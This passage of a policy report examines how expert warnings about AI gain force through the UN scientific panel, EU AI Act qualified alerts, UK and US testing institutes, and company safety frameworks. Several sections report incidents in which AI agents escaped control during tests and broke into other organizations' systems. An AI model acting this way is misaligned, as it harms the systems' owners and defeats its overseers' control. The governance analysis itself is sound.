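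Voting blocs could also weaken the protection. Oweke's former negotiating bloc of 134 developing countries makes up about 69% of the UN's 193 member states. If the council's seats matched the UN's membership, the bloc's members would hold about 28 of the 40 and could rewrite the report alone if they voted together. They might hold fewer, because the proposal leaves most seats to elections and would encourage the Assembly to include the leading AI countries. A drafter could also require any amendment to have support from several regions.

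No government may edit the UN Panel's reports. The Panel says it had full discretion over the content, and nothing in resolution 79/325 contradicts this. Governments still have some leverage, because the Assembly may decide in 2027 whether the Panel continues, and because the Panel depends on voluntary contributions, which have so far come from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund. Experts who want the work to continue therefore have a reason not to offend governments. Tucker and colleagues propose pooling the donations so that no government's money pays for a particular report. A fixed term that no review could shorten would also help.

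Where governments have the right to edit, the experts should publish their last draft next to the approved version. Readers can then see whether the edits mostly make sentences clearer, in which case the process is working, or repeatedly remove mentions of the same country or company.

### Whether the experts may publish unasked

The UN panel says policymakers face an "evidence dilemma", in which they can act now on insufficient evidence or wait for better evidence and find that it is too late to act. It cites a study which found that the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, the tasks would become 3.3 to 8 times longer between annual reports, and even a good report may describe systems that companies have already replaced. With the six-monthly updates in the Oxford proposal, the tasks would become 1.8 to 2.8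 times longer between updates.

An adviser who has to wait for a request is slower still, and a decision-maker can avoid hearing about a danger by not asking. Resolution 79/325 deals with this by letting the UN panel issue thematic briefs "as it deems necessary". The experts have started to do so, according to *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), a blog post from New York University's Center on International Cooperation.

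Morse and colleagues would go a little further. Council members could ask for an ad hoc report, but the chair of each working group would have the final say on its topics. The group would release a preliminary draft as soon as its own members had approved it, before the senior experts gave their views. The council could later keep a warning out of the annual report, but the draft would already be public.

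Publishing quickly has risks. Oweke, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, notes that the UN panel's briefs get less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports. If a brief turns out to be a false alarm, governments may ignore the next one. A mandate could, for example, require two outside reviewers to respond within a week and the experts to label the brief as provisional.

Whatever the publication rules, experts can only report the evidence they have. The UN panel may only synthesize and analyze existing research, so it can't test a model itself. If a company discovers a dangerous capability and keeps it secret, the panel will have no research on it to summarize. The Carnegie Endowment warned that waiting for peer review would also exclude the most current information held by AI companies. A body that has to warn of new dangers therefore needs access to unpublished test results,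 with rules on how much of them it may reveal.

A designer can check whether the rule works by recording when the experts first discuss a danger and when they publish something about it. Gaps of several months suggest they need more freedom or more staff. Several withdrawn warnings in a year suggest they need better review. Some bodies can attach legal consequences to a warning, as the EU does with qualified alerts.

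### Whether anyone has to answer

The UN Panel can publish what it likes, but Resolution 79/325 doesn't require governments to respond. The General Assembly only "encourages" UN bodies to consider the Panel's work, and only when they help countries build their capacity to use and govern AI. The Panel's co-chairs may update the Assembly up to twice a year and hear governments' views. Governments can question the experts at these sessions without having to say what they will do about a finding.

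A duty to consider the Panel's report would be hard to write for the UN. Congress was able to require the US Consumer Product Safety Commission to consider its panel's report because a single agency made the decision. The Global Dialogue can't make binding decisions, and the 193 governments decide separately. A weaker duty might still work. The Dialogue's co-chairs already write a summary of each meeting, and the General Assembly could require them to list the Panel's main findings and say which governments dispute them.

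Inside a company or a national regulator, the duty can be much stricter. A clause might read as follows:

> The board shall publish its decision to accept or reject a recommendation within 14 days of receiving it. If the board rejects the recommendation, it shall say which finding it disputes or which other interest it has put first. If the board does not reply within 14 days, the recommendation counts as rejected, and the board must give its reasons within a further seven days.

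The second sentence separates two kinds of disagreement. If the board thinks the testers overestimated the risk, the testers should be able to reply with evidence. If the board accepts the estimate but thinks the benefits justify the risk, the testers have done their job and the public can judge the board. The last sentence stops the board from avoiding an awkward question by staying silent. In an emergency the board could act first and publish its reasons later, so the duty to give reasons need not slow it down. Where publication would help attackers, the board could send its reasons to a regulator instead.

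There are good arguments against even a well-written duty to reply. Replies take staff time, and a board that has to answer every recommendation may ask for fewer of them. It may also accept bad advice to avoid having to explain a rejection. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, this would shift real authority to the advisers and leave the board with formal authority. Requiring a short explanation for acceptance too would reduce the incentive to accept bad advice.

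Empty replies are easy to detect. If the board's responses to two recommendations could be swapped without a reader noticing, the board is complying with the rule without considering the advice.

### What the UN panel has changed so far

The Panel worked fast, producing its preliminary report in about three months after first meeting in March 2026. It held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. At the launch, Guterres told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). That was a policy message, and leaving it to him let the experts keep to their mandate.

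The first Global Dialogue followed in Geneva on July 6 and 7. *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*, a notice from the civil society project CADE, reports more than 3,000 participants, with delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. According to the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, participants discussed the Panel's findings in four thematic groups. The UN had published the full text of the report in English and French, and participants had only five days to read it before the meeting.

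The Dialogue's co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, released their summary in September. They saw four areas of emerging agreement: AI's benefits depend on weighing opportunities against risks and on building countries' capacity; gaps in computing power and skills hold many countries back; human rights and children need protection; and no government or company can govern AI alone. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces the four areas.

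Much of this resembles the Panel's report, but the resemblance is weak evidence of influence. The General Assembly had already put capacity gaps, digital divides and human rights on the Dialogue's agenda in August 2025, before the Panel had any members. The attention to child protection is more likely to reflect the Panel's influence, since the Panel gave the topic a prominent place and the Assembly's list did not mention it. But governments also had other reasons to care about child protection. The Panel cited an April news report about countries restricting children's access to social media.

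The four areas also leave out one of the Panel's most serious warnings, that no reliable methods exist for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems. Some governments may have taken the warning seriously without reaching agreement, but nothing in the four areas commits anyone to act on it. The Panel has shown that it can write a report quickly and get a large audience for it, but nobody has yet shown that the report changed a government's decision.

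The second Dialogue will be a better test. It will take place in New York on May 3 and 4, 2027, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page, and the Panel's next annual report will inform it. In October 2026 the President of the General Assembly appointed the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea as co-chairs. Their task is harder than their predecessors', because the resolution requires them to hold talks among governments and agree on "common understandings on priority areas". The result will feed into a UN review of digital cooperation in September 2027. The Center on International Cooperation notes that governments still disagree about the scope, priorities and institutions of AI governance.

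To measure the Panel's influence, researchers should record governments' positions before the 2027 report comes out. If the common understandings then include something the 2025 resolution did not, such as control of autonomous systems, and governments that had opposed including it cite the Panel when they change their minds, that would be reasonable evidence that the advice mattered.

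## Giving technical warnings legal effect in the EU, the UK and the US

The UN Panel can publish a warning about AI, but no government has to respond to it. In the EU, a similar group of experts can send a formal warning, called a qualified alert, to an office of the European Commission, which then has two weeks to decide whether to act. The UK and the US have institutes that test AI models themselves but cannot make a company act on the results.

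### Who does what under the AI Act

The AI Act has special rules for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, lists four bodies that help carry out the Act at EU level, of which only the AI Office has enforcement powers. The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. It investigates, and the Commission makes the formal decisions.

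The other three bodies advise. The AI Board has one representative from each member state. The AI Office must inform or consult the Board before taking some steps, but the Board cannot veto them. The Advisory Forum advises on broad matters such as technical standards. The European Commission chose its 174 members from more than 700 applicants in industry, civil society and academia. According to The Brussels Times, the EU's agencies for cybersecurity and fundamental rights also have permanent places in the Forum.

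Only the third, the Scientific Panel, can send a qualified alert. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) limits the Panel to 60 experts, serving two-year terms. At least four fifths must be nationals of EU countries or of Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway, with no more than three from any one of those countries. They may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. The European Commission has to publish their declarations of interest. Tucker and colleagues could not find such declarations in the UN panel's report.

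The experts also depend on the Commission in other ways. The AI Office and the Commission's research center run the Panel's secretariat, and the Panel cannot adopt its own rules of procedure without the secretariat's agreement. This arrangement avoids paying for a second staff, but it gives much of the organizational function to the office that receives the warnings. The Commission also appoints the chair, although the members recommend one. The rules provide pay only for tasks the AI Office requests, so experts who prepare an alert on their own initiative apparently do so unpaid.

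The EU also went without the Panel's warnings for most of a year because the Commission appointed the experts late. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* that the Commission would rely on the Panel's alerts during that year. But the Commission did not appoint the Panel until June 1, 2026, ten months into that year, according to its announcement, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (European Commission, 2026).

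### How the experts issue an alert

Under *Article 90* of the AI Act, the Panel may send an alert when it has "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for "systemic risk". Providers of models that meet those conditions have extra duties, such as assessing and reducing risks. The Act presumes that a model meets them if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, 2026). The Commission can also classify a model trained with less computation as posing systemic risk if it is just as capable.

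"Reason to suspect" is a low standard of proof. In the network-attack example, the experts would only have to show that three successes in twenty runs gave them reason to suspect a concrete risk in Europe, without showing that the model's true success rate was above some limit. The alert must include the facts, the reasons for the alert and a contact at the company.

But the experts first have to learn of the test, which the company may not have published. They can ask the Commission to demand documents from the company, but under the European Commission's 2025 rules the request requires a rapporteur (an expert whom the secretariat has put in charge of the task) and the support of a third of the members, or 20 on a panel of 60. The rapporteur must also show that the task is impossible without the documents. The AI Office must decide within two weeks of a complete request and give the Panel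 its reasons if it refuses.

If the AI Office agrees and the company hands over the documents, only the rapporteur and up to two other experts may read them. The Panel then needs a simple majority of all its members, or 31 of 60, to issue the alert, so at least 28 votes would have to come from members who had not seen the evidence. Limiting access protects trade secrets, but most of the Panel must trust up to three colleagues on the point they are voting on.

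An alert needs a majority of all the Panel's members, not just of those voting, so an expert who does not answer has the same effect as one who votes no. If 15 of the 60 members are away in August, for example, 31 of the remaining 45, or 69%, have to agree. The Panel's rules of procedure have to cover voting by "silence procedure", in which a proposal usually passes unless members object by a deadline. Using it for alerts would make the Panel less likely to miss a real risk but more likely to raise a false alarm, because absent experts would count as agreeing. It would also be open to legal challenge, since the regulation requires a majority decision and silence is weak evidence of one.

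Nothing sets a deadline for the vote.

### What the AI Office has to do with it

The AI Office has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to evaluate it and decide whether to use its powers under Articles 91 to 93 of the Act, which cover information, testing and measures. If it decides to use none of them, it closes the alert.

The AI Office can postpone the deadline by asking the experts for more information, because the alert does not count as complete until they supply it. A good-faith question about a test may prevent a false alarm, but the Office could also ask questions just to gain time, since there is no limit on how often it may ask.

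The 2025 rules require the AI Office to give reasons when it refuses the Panel's request for company documents, but do not mention reasons for closing an alert. The Office must also report regularly to the AI Board on the document requests it has received, but it has to tell the Board about an alert only before acting on it. National governments might therefore never hear of an alert that the Office closed. The Panel could try to rely on the EU's general duty to give reasons for decisions, but it would have been easier to write the duty to respond into the regulation.

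Lawyers could argue about whether the Office may close a well-founded alert. According to Recital 163, part of the AI Act's preamble, alerts "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations", but Article 90 provides only that the Commission "may" use its powers. A recital can help a court interpret an article but cannot override it. So the Commission must consider the alert but need not do anything more.

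Companies that build products on someone else's model can also complain to the European Commission that the model's provider has broken the AI Act (*Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models*, 2026). If the Commission opens proceedings after such a complaint, it must hear the complainant before closing them. The Scientific Panel has no equivalent right when the AI Office closes an alert.

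### Information, testing and measures

If the AI Office takes up the alert, it usually starts by requesting information. Article 91 allows the Commission to demand a company's safety documents and anything else it needs to check compliance. The Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company before sending a request, which must set a deadline.

The next step is to test the model, which the AI Office may do under *Article 92* after consulting the Board. If it only wants to check compliance, it must first have found the company's documents insufficient. That condition does not apply when it is investigating a systemic risk, which the article links in particular to qualified alerts. In an urgent case, the Office could therefore test the model without first reviewing the company's documents.

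*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) describes the access the European Commission can have to a company's AI model. The Commission may demand the source code and the weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves). It may also ask for every level of access that the company's own employees have, and can make the company switch off logging so that the company does not learn what the testers are trying. Members of the Scientific Panel can do the testing without a separate selection procedure, but the Commission must consider whether the job would affect their independence in other Panel work.

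Under Article 93, the Commission may then ask the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also ask for safeguards if the tests raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. If the company instead offers safeguards during a dialogue, the Commission can make that offer binding and end the matter.

These requests are enforceable. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for intentionally or negligently ignoring one. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the limit would be €1.5 billion. The same limit applies to a company that withholds documents or refuses access to its model. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must give the company its preliminary findings and at least 21 days to respond. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine.

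| Step | Who decides | Deadline for the authority | Free to do nothing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuing an alert | 31 of the Panel's 60 members | None | Yes |
| Handling the alert | AI Office | Two weeks once the alert is complete | No, but it may close the alert |
| Requesting information (Article 91) | Commission | None | Yes |
| Testing the model (Article 92) | AI Office, after consulting the Board | None | Yes |
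| Requesting measures (Article 93) | Commission | None | Yes |
| Imposing a fine (Article 101) | Commission | Five years, which most steps restart, up to ten in all plus any time in court | Yes |

The company has a deadline at almost every stage, while the authorities have only one short deadline, at the start. Suppose the experts take a week to vote. The AI Office asks a question after ten days, gets an answer four days later and then uses its full two weeks. Five weeks have now passed before it has to decide whether to act. If the company then has three weeks to send documents and the tests take four, the Commission gets its results after twelve weeks, though nobody has broken a rule or been especially slow. Going straight to testing would save three weeks.

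### Acting before the investigation is finished

The 2026 regulation lets the Commission act faster when there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or certain other public interests. The Commission may then order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, the regulation took effect on August 10, 2026.

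The Commission can issue an interim order only if it finds, on a first look at the evidence, that the company has broken the AI Act. A qualified alert requires only a suspected risk. If the company had done every assessment the law required and released its network-attacking model anyway, the experts could send an alert, but the Commission might have no grounds for an interim order.

The power may also be vulnerable in court. CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology companies, objected to the draft in its *Consultation Response to AI Office Consultation on Detailed Arrangements* (2026). It argued that EU law allowed such orders against AI systems but not against general-purpose models, on which many other products depend, and that companies would have no right to be heard. The Commission kept the power in the final text and added no right to a hearing before an interim order.

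CCIA Europe has an interest in weaker powers, but part of its argument is strong. The AI Act authorized the Commission to write detailed arrangements for testing models and procedural safeguards for fining companies, and an order to keep a model off the market is hard to describe as either. The Commission can reply that Article 93 already allows it to request a restriction, so the regulation only lets it do so sooner. A court might accept that, but until one does, officials have a reason to hesitate when they need to act quickly. Article 101 also does not list ignoring an interim order as a ground for a fine, so the Commission might have to fine the company for the original breach instead. The regulation sets no expiry date for interim orders.

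### What happened after August 2, 2026

The European Commission's enforcement powers began on August 2, just after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organizations' systems during tests. Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026) reports that both companies had already told the Commission privately, and that an official left open whether it would follow up more formally.

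The European Commission describes technical dialogues with companies as "a first tool of choice" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, a page of answers to common questions. It keeps its formal powers for cases where these dialogues are not enough.

Its first formal requests for information went out in August. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on August 26 that more than 30 companies had received them, so the date of August 29 given in an account on Mondaq, which publishes articles by law firms, must be too late. The Commission confirmed the number on September 1 but did not name the companies, according to AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

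The figure of "more than 30" may overstate the safety effort. According to the account on Mondaq, there were two sets of requests, and the figure covers only the set about copyright and training data. The other set asked about safety, security, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission also did not write to every developer. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, explained that the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some of them.

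In September, the Commission was examining a report from OpenAI about agents that had taken over pages of a German wiki (ABC Color, *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI*, 2026). In October, Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) relayed a Euronews report that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. This seems to have meant asking the companies questions, since Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* (December 4) quotes a Commission spokesperson who said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that each company received two requests and that the replies came on November 24. Unnamed sources told Bloomberg that formal proceedings could begin in December or January.

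Four months after its powers began, the Commission was still publicly at the Article 91 stage with both companies. A faster alert from the experts would not have helped, because the Commission had known about the incidents from the start and the delay came after the warning. Part of the delay may be reasonable, since the attacks were over and the Commission wanted to know whether they had affected anyone in Europe.

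Part of the difficulty is that lawyers disagree about how far the AI Act reaches, as Constantin notes. The Act exempts some research and development before a product reaches the market, and the agents broke out during internal tests. But KultureGeek points to Article 55, which requires providers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce risks that arise from developing them. If the exemption applies, an alert about an unreleased model might have no legal effect. Even if Article 55 applies, the Commission would need to demand safeguards inside the company, because withdrawing a model from the market does little about one that is attacking networks from its developer's own computers.

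There is no public sign that the Scientific Panel has issued a qualified alert. The European Commission's page on the Panel, updated on November 5, lists a special meeting on October 9 about models escaping human control, but no alert. The Panel may still have sent one in confidence. The Commission's 2025 rules require the secretariat to publish the experts' opinions and recommendations, with exceptions for trade secrets and the EU's "strategic interests", but they don't require it to publish alerts.

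### The UK and US institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, employs technical staff to test advanced models and relies on companies to give them access. That has sometimes worked better than having a law. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI*, written before the EU's powers began, reports that the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model without getting access, while the British institute had already tested it. OpenAI, however, had voluntarily offered the Commission access to a cybersecurity model.

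A company may be more willing to let in a tester that cannot punish it. The company gets expert testing, often before release, and can fix what the testers find. But it can also stop cooperating, so an institute that needs access to the next model has a reason to be tactful about the current one, much as the UN panel has a reason not to offend its donors. The EU no longer has to depend on companies' goodwill, because it can demand access and fine a company that refuses.

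The British institute has no binding powers over AI companies. If it found that the model in the network-attack example was too dangerous to release, it could tell the company, warn ministers and publish the result. The company could change its plans, and ministers could put pressure on it. Regulators could act if the model broke a law they already enforced, such as data protection law. But the institute's finding would not start any legal procedure, and nobody would have to respond by a set date.

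The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, is in a similar position. The Commerce Department formed it in June 2025 by renaming the US AI Safety Institute, and assigned it to test models under voluntary agreements with companies. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops measurements and standards but does not regulate. Other agencies can act on its findings if a law gives them the power to do so. The Commerce Department can restrict some exports, and the Federal Trade Commission can pursue companies that deceive consumers. Neither power was designed to stop a dangerous model from being released in the US.

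In October 2026 President Trump also announced a "Super Intelligence Force". Its powers are unclear. The announcement alone could not give it power over private companies, because a president needs authority from Congress or the Constitution to give them orders. The force could still matter if it brings together officials who already have such authority, or who decide which AI models the government buys. But without a written rule on what the force must do when CAISI reports a danger, CAISI's reports would have another recipient but no more legal effect.

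| | EU Scientific Panel | UK AI Security Institute | US CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests models | Members may, if the Commission appoints them | Yes | Yes |
| Access to models | The Commission can demand it | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Binding powers over companies | None | None | None |
| Effect of a warning | AI Office has to decide whether to act | No set procedure | No set procedure |
| Who can act on it | AI Office and Commission | The company, ministers, existing regulators | The company, agencies with relevant powers |

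### What a right to trigger a procedure adds

A qualified alert adds almost nothing to the Commission's powers. The Commission sent its requests for information in 2026 with no known alert, and it could also test a model or ask for its withdrawal without one. The main effect of an alert is to make a danger harder for the Commission to ignore. An official can put aside a published report without deciding anything, but one who receives an alert has to open a file and, within two weeks of the file's completion, either act or close it. If an attack follows, investigators can find out who closed the file and what the experts had told that official.

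When the EU's experts suspect that a company is hiding a dangerous result, they can also use the alert to bring the case to officials with the power to demand the documents and the model. By contrast, the UN panel can only summarize existing research, and the British institute can test only what companies show it.

Publishing a report has a different advantage, which is that banks, hospitals and other governments can read it and protect themselves even if the authorities do nothing. A confidential alert reaches only one office, and that office may have reasons to wait that are unrelated to the evidence. Bloomberg notes that proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could raise tensions with the United States, where Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American companies. The Commission is entitled to weigh that, since it is a policy question. But if both the alert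 and the decision stay secret, outsiders can't tell whether the Commission rejected the experts' evidence or accepted the risk.

A designer could give the experts both rights. They would send the alert in confidence, so that attackers do not learn of a weakness before the company can fix it. The office could pause the deadline once to ask for more evidence, and would have to give the experts and the member states its reasons if it closed the alert. After a fixed period, perhaps 90 days, the experts could publish a version of the alert without trade secrets or instructions that would help an attacker. The office would therefore know from the start that its decision would become public.

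## Dividing the roles inside an AI company

The EU's experts can send an alert only after they hear of a dangerous result, and the first people to see one usually work for the company that built the model. The company can also act faster than any authority, because it needs nobody's permission to hold back its product. But it also pays the testers, earns money from a release and chooses who decides whether to release the model. Unless the company has divided these roles well, a warning may not get past the testers' manager.

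### From test result to release decision at OpenAI

OpenAI described its procedure in version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, dated April 2025. In the network-attack example, staff would decide which test scores would be signs of a dangerous level of capability, then run automated tests before release. They would put the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, the internal team of safety leaders. The group can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed a threshold, or it can ask for a "deep dive", in which outside experts might try to get the model to perform better.

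If the model has crossed OpenAI's "High" threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report. It covers the ways the model could lead to severe harm, the safeguards against each, how well they work, how much risk remains and where the information is weak. The group then makes its recommendation, which may be a more limited release. The chief executive, or someone they name, makes the final decision.

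OpenAI defines severe harm differently across its documents. In the Preparedness Framework, it means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In the Frontier Governance Framework, it means 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A network attack that caused $1 billion in damage would therefore roughly meet the second definition but fall far short of the first. OpenAI acknowledges that the definitions may differ, but a recommendation that calls a risk of severe harm "low" means little unless the advisers say which definition they used.

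The Safety Advisory Group also makes some decisions itself. It approves the threat models, which describe how a capability could lead to severe harm, and it makes the final decision when staff are unsure whether the framework covers a model. Deciding coverage may matter more than any recommendation, since the framework requires neither report for models it doesn't cover.

The group also has to answer the policy question of whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The framework doesn't include a numerical threshold for this, so two equally competent experts could accept the same 1-in-200 estimate and still disagree on the answer.

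OpenAI also asks the group to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". As a result, the company may account for the downsides of caution twice. Suppose the testers think the filters should stop 99% of attack requests, but the group asks for 97% to avoid annoying legitimate customers. The leadership worries about the same customers and settles for 95%. It may believe it has moved only slightly from the experts' view, although five times as many attack requests get through as the testers wanted. The group could prevent this by reporting the testers' figure next to its own.

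### Who can overrule whom

Appendix B of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gives the company's leadership a lot of control over its advisory group. The leadership appoints the members, who are OpenAI leaders themselves, to renewable one-year terms. It also appoints the chair, who makes any final decisions for the group. An adviser who delays a profitable model may lose her seat within a year and still have to work for the people she frustrated.

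The leadership can also decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". Without this rule, the group could block a release just by not finishing its work, which would give it a veto that nobody intended. But the rule also lets a chief executive who expects an unwelcome recommendation decide before it arrives. Requiring the leadership to record why it did not wait would make that harder without slowing anything down.

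Employees may ask for a summary of the test results and of the group's recommendation, although OpenAI can withhold very sensitive details. The company promises to publish its reasons for major releases but does not promise to publish the recommendation, so outsiders can't apply the test of real authority that Aghion and Tirole suggested, which is to count how often the leadership overrules its advisers.

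The board sits above the leadership, and its role has changed several times. The first version of the framework, from December 2023, gave the directors a veto over release decisions, according to MediaNama's *OpenAI to establish a Safety Advisory Group for reviewing frontier AI models* (2023). In May 2024, OpenAI announced the board's Safety and Security Committee, which included chief executive Sam Altman. That September, the company made it an independent oversight committee led by computer scientist Zico Kolter, according to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). The committee could now delay a release until the company met safety criteria, as Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren* reported.

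Appendix B, written seven months later, doesn't mention a power to delay. It lets the committee review decisions and demand reports from leadership, and lets the full board reverse a decision or order a different course. Delaware's attorney general, who reviewed OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, said the committee could halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it, so on paper its veto is strong.

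The committee can use its veto only if it hears about a problem in time, and Appendix B does not make a release wait for the committee. The appendix also does not give the Safety Advisory Group a right to bring a rejected recommendation to the directors. The directors get their information from the leadership they are supposed to check. OpenAI could fix this with one sentence requiring that any rejected recommendation go to the committee the same day, with the leadership's reasons, and before release where possible.

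In the EU, another board is involved because the Frontier Governance Framework makes OpenAI's Irish subsidiary the legal provider of the company's riskiest models there. The subsidiary's directors oversee the risks of those models in the EU. A US company, OpenAI OpCo, is responsible for complying with California's law. The framework does not explain what happens if the Irish directors object to a release that the American leadership has approved. Since the subsidiary belongs to the same group, its directors would need unusual independence to maintain their objection for long.

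Both boards also receive important changes to the Frontier Governance Framework "for oversight", which is weaker than a right to approve them. OpenAI's legal department manages the revisions, and the company must publish its reasons for important changes within 30 days.

After its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI began changing its process. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published in August, said the company would revise its Preparedness Framework and expected on-call staff to pause suspicious activity without waiting for the leadership. By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before outside release. The review before internal use is an improvement, because a model can do damage before any customer has it. However, OpenAI's *Managing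 frontier AI risk* (2026) says only that the results "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, which leaves it unclear who decides whether the group sees them.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Early versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy tied required safeguards to levels of capability and had the company appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and it now relies heavily on Risk Reports, which describe the overall danger from the company's models every three to six months.

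The new version also gives several people and bodies a chance to block major advances in capability. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, lists the chief science officer, the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no Anthropic shares and can elect directors of the company. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers Anthropic selects. This lets people with no shares to protect reject a reviewer who seems too friendly to the company. OpenAI's Appendix B has no similar provision.

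Mowshowitz doubts that any of this binds Anthropic, since the company can change the policy whenever it likes. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July 8, less than five months after version 3.0. Frequent revision is sensible when the technology changes this fast, but it means trustees have to keep rereading the policy to know what they can block. It also lets a company try to remove a veto it finds inconvenient. A veto is safer if its holder must consent to any change to it.

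Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, a model that reaches an alert threshold needs a response plan, which internal councils such as the AGI Safety Council review and approve. This gives the councils more power than OpenAI's advisers have. However, Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, leads the AGI Safety Council, so the decision remains with senior insiders.

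| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses | Staff, then the Safety Advisory Group | Staff, with outside reviews of some Risk Reports | Staff |
| Who decides | Chief executive or a delegate | Management, with several possible vetoes on major advances | Internal councils approve response plans |
| Who can overrule | The board; its safety committee can halt a release | The board and the Trust, on major advances | Nobody named |
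| Who picks the reviewers | The leadership | Anthropic, with the Trust's approval | Google |

In all three companies, the staff who produce the evidence depend on their employer for their pay. Anthropic's Trust comes closest to giving a say to people who are neither employees nor shareholders, but it relies on management and the reviewers for information.

### Outside ethics boards

Some technology companies have tried to solve the problem of pay by seeking outside advice. Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, had an AI ethics board made up largely of academics and civil liberties experts. In 2019 the board advised against putting face recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed. In May 2022 the board voted 8 to 4 against a small police trial of Taser-armed drones.

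On June 2, nine days after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive announced plans to develop such drones for schools. The board objected publicly. Axon paused the project within days, but nine members resigned anyway, saying they had lost faith in the company.

Axon was free to reject the board's advice. Its worse failure was announcing a much more sensitive use than the one the board had voted on, without giving the board a proper chance to consider it. The members' public objection may have helped to stop the project, though many other people also criticized it. Resigning briefly brought them more attention, but left them with no influence over what Axon did next.

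In March 2019 Google named eight outsiders to an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, and it dissolved the council nine days after announcing it. More than 2,000 employees had signed a petition against one member, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender people and immigrants, and another member had dropped out. The case shows that a company can't make a body legitimate just by choosing people from different political camps, because staff and the public may reject the choice. Because the council never gave any advice, we can't know whether Google would have listened.

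*How to Design an AI Ethics Board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) breaks the design into choices about responsibilities, legal structure, membership, decision-making and resources. Google got into trouble over membership. Axon's board seems to have had suitable members but weak decision-making rules, since the company did not have to consult it before announcing a product or respond to its vote.

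An AI company could pay safety reviewers through a trust from which it can't take the money back. Meta funds its Oversight Board this way, and the board can overturn the company's decisions on individual posts. A trust would protect the reviewers' salaries, but they would still need the company's permission to see an unreleased model.

### What happened to OpenAI's Preparedness team

Advisers also depend on the staff who gather their evidence. OpenAI set up its Preparedness team in October 2023 to test advanced models for catastrophic risks, and the team's reports were to be the basis for recommendations about releases. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July.

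OpenAI denies the *Financial Times* report, which the newspaper has not withdrawn. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told TNW, which added the denial to its article *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). The spokesperson said the research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) carried the same statement.

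TNW notes that nobody disputes that senior staff in existing teams now handle areas such as biological and cyber risks. The two accounts differ on whether this arrangement still amounts to a team. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* reports that OpenAI described the change as a way to streamline before selling shares to the public. Dylan Scandinaro, who had led Preparedness for about five months, moved to studying the implications of self-improving AI.

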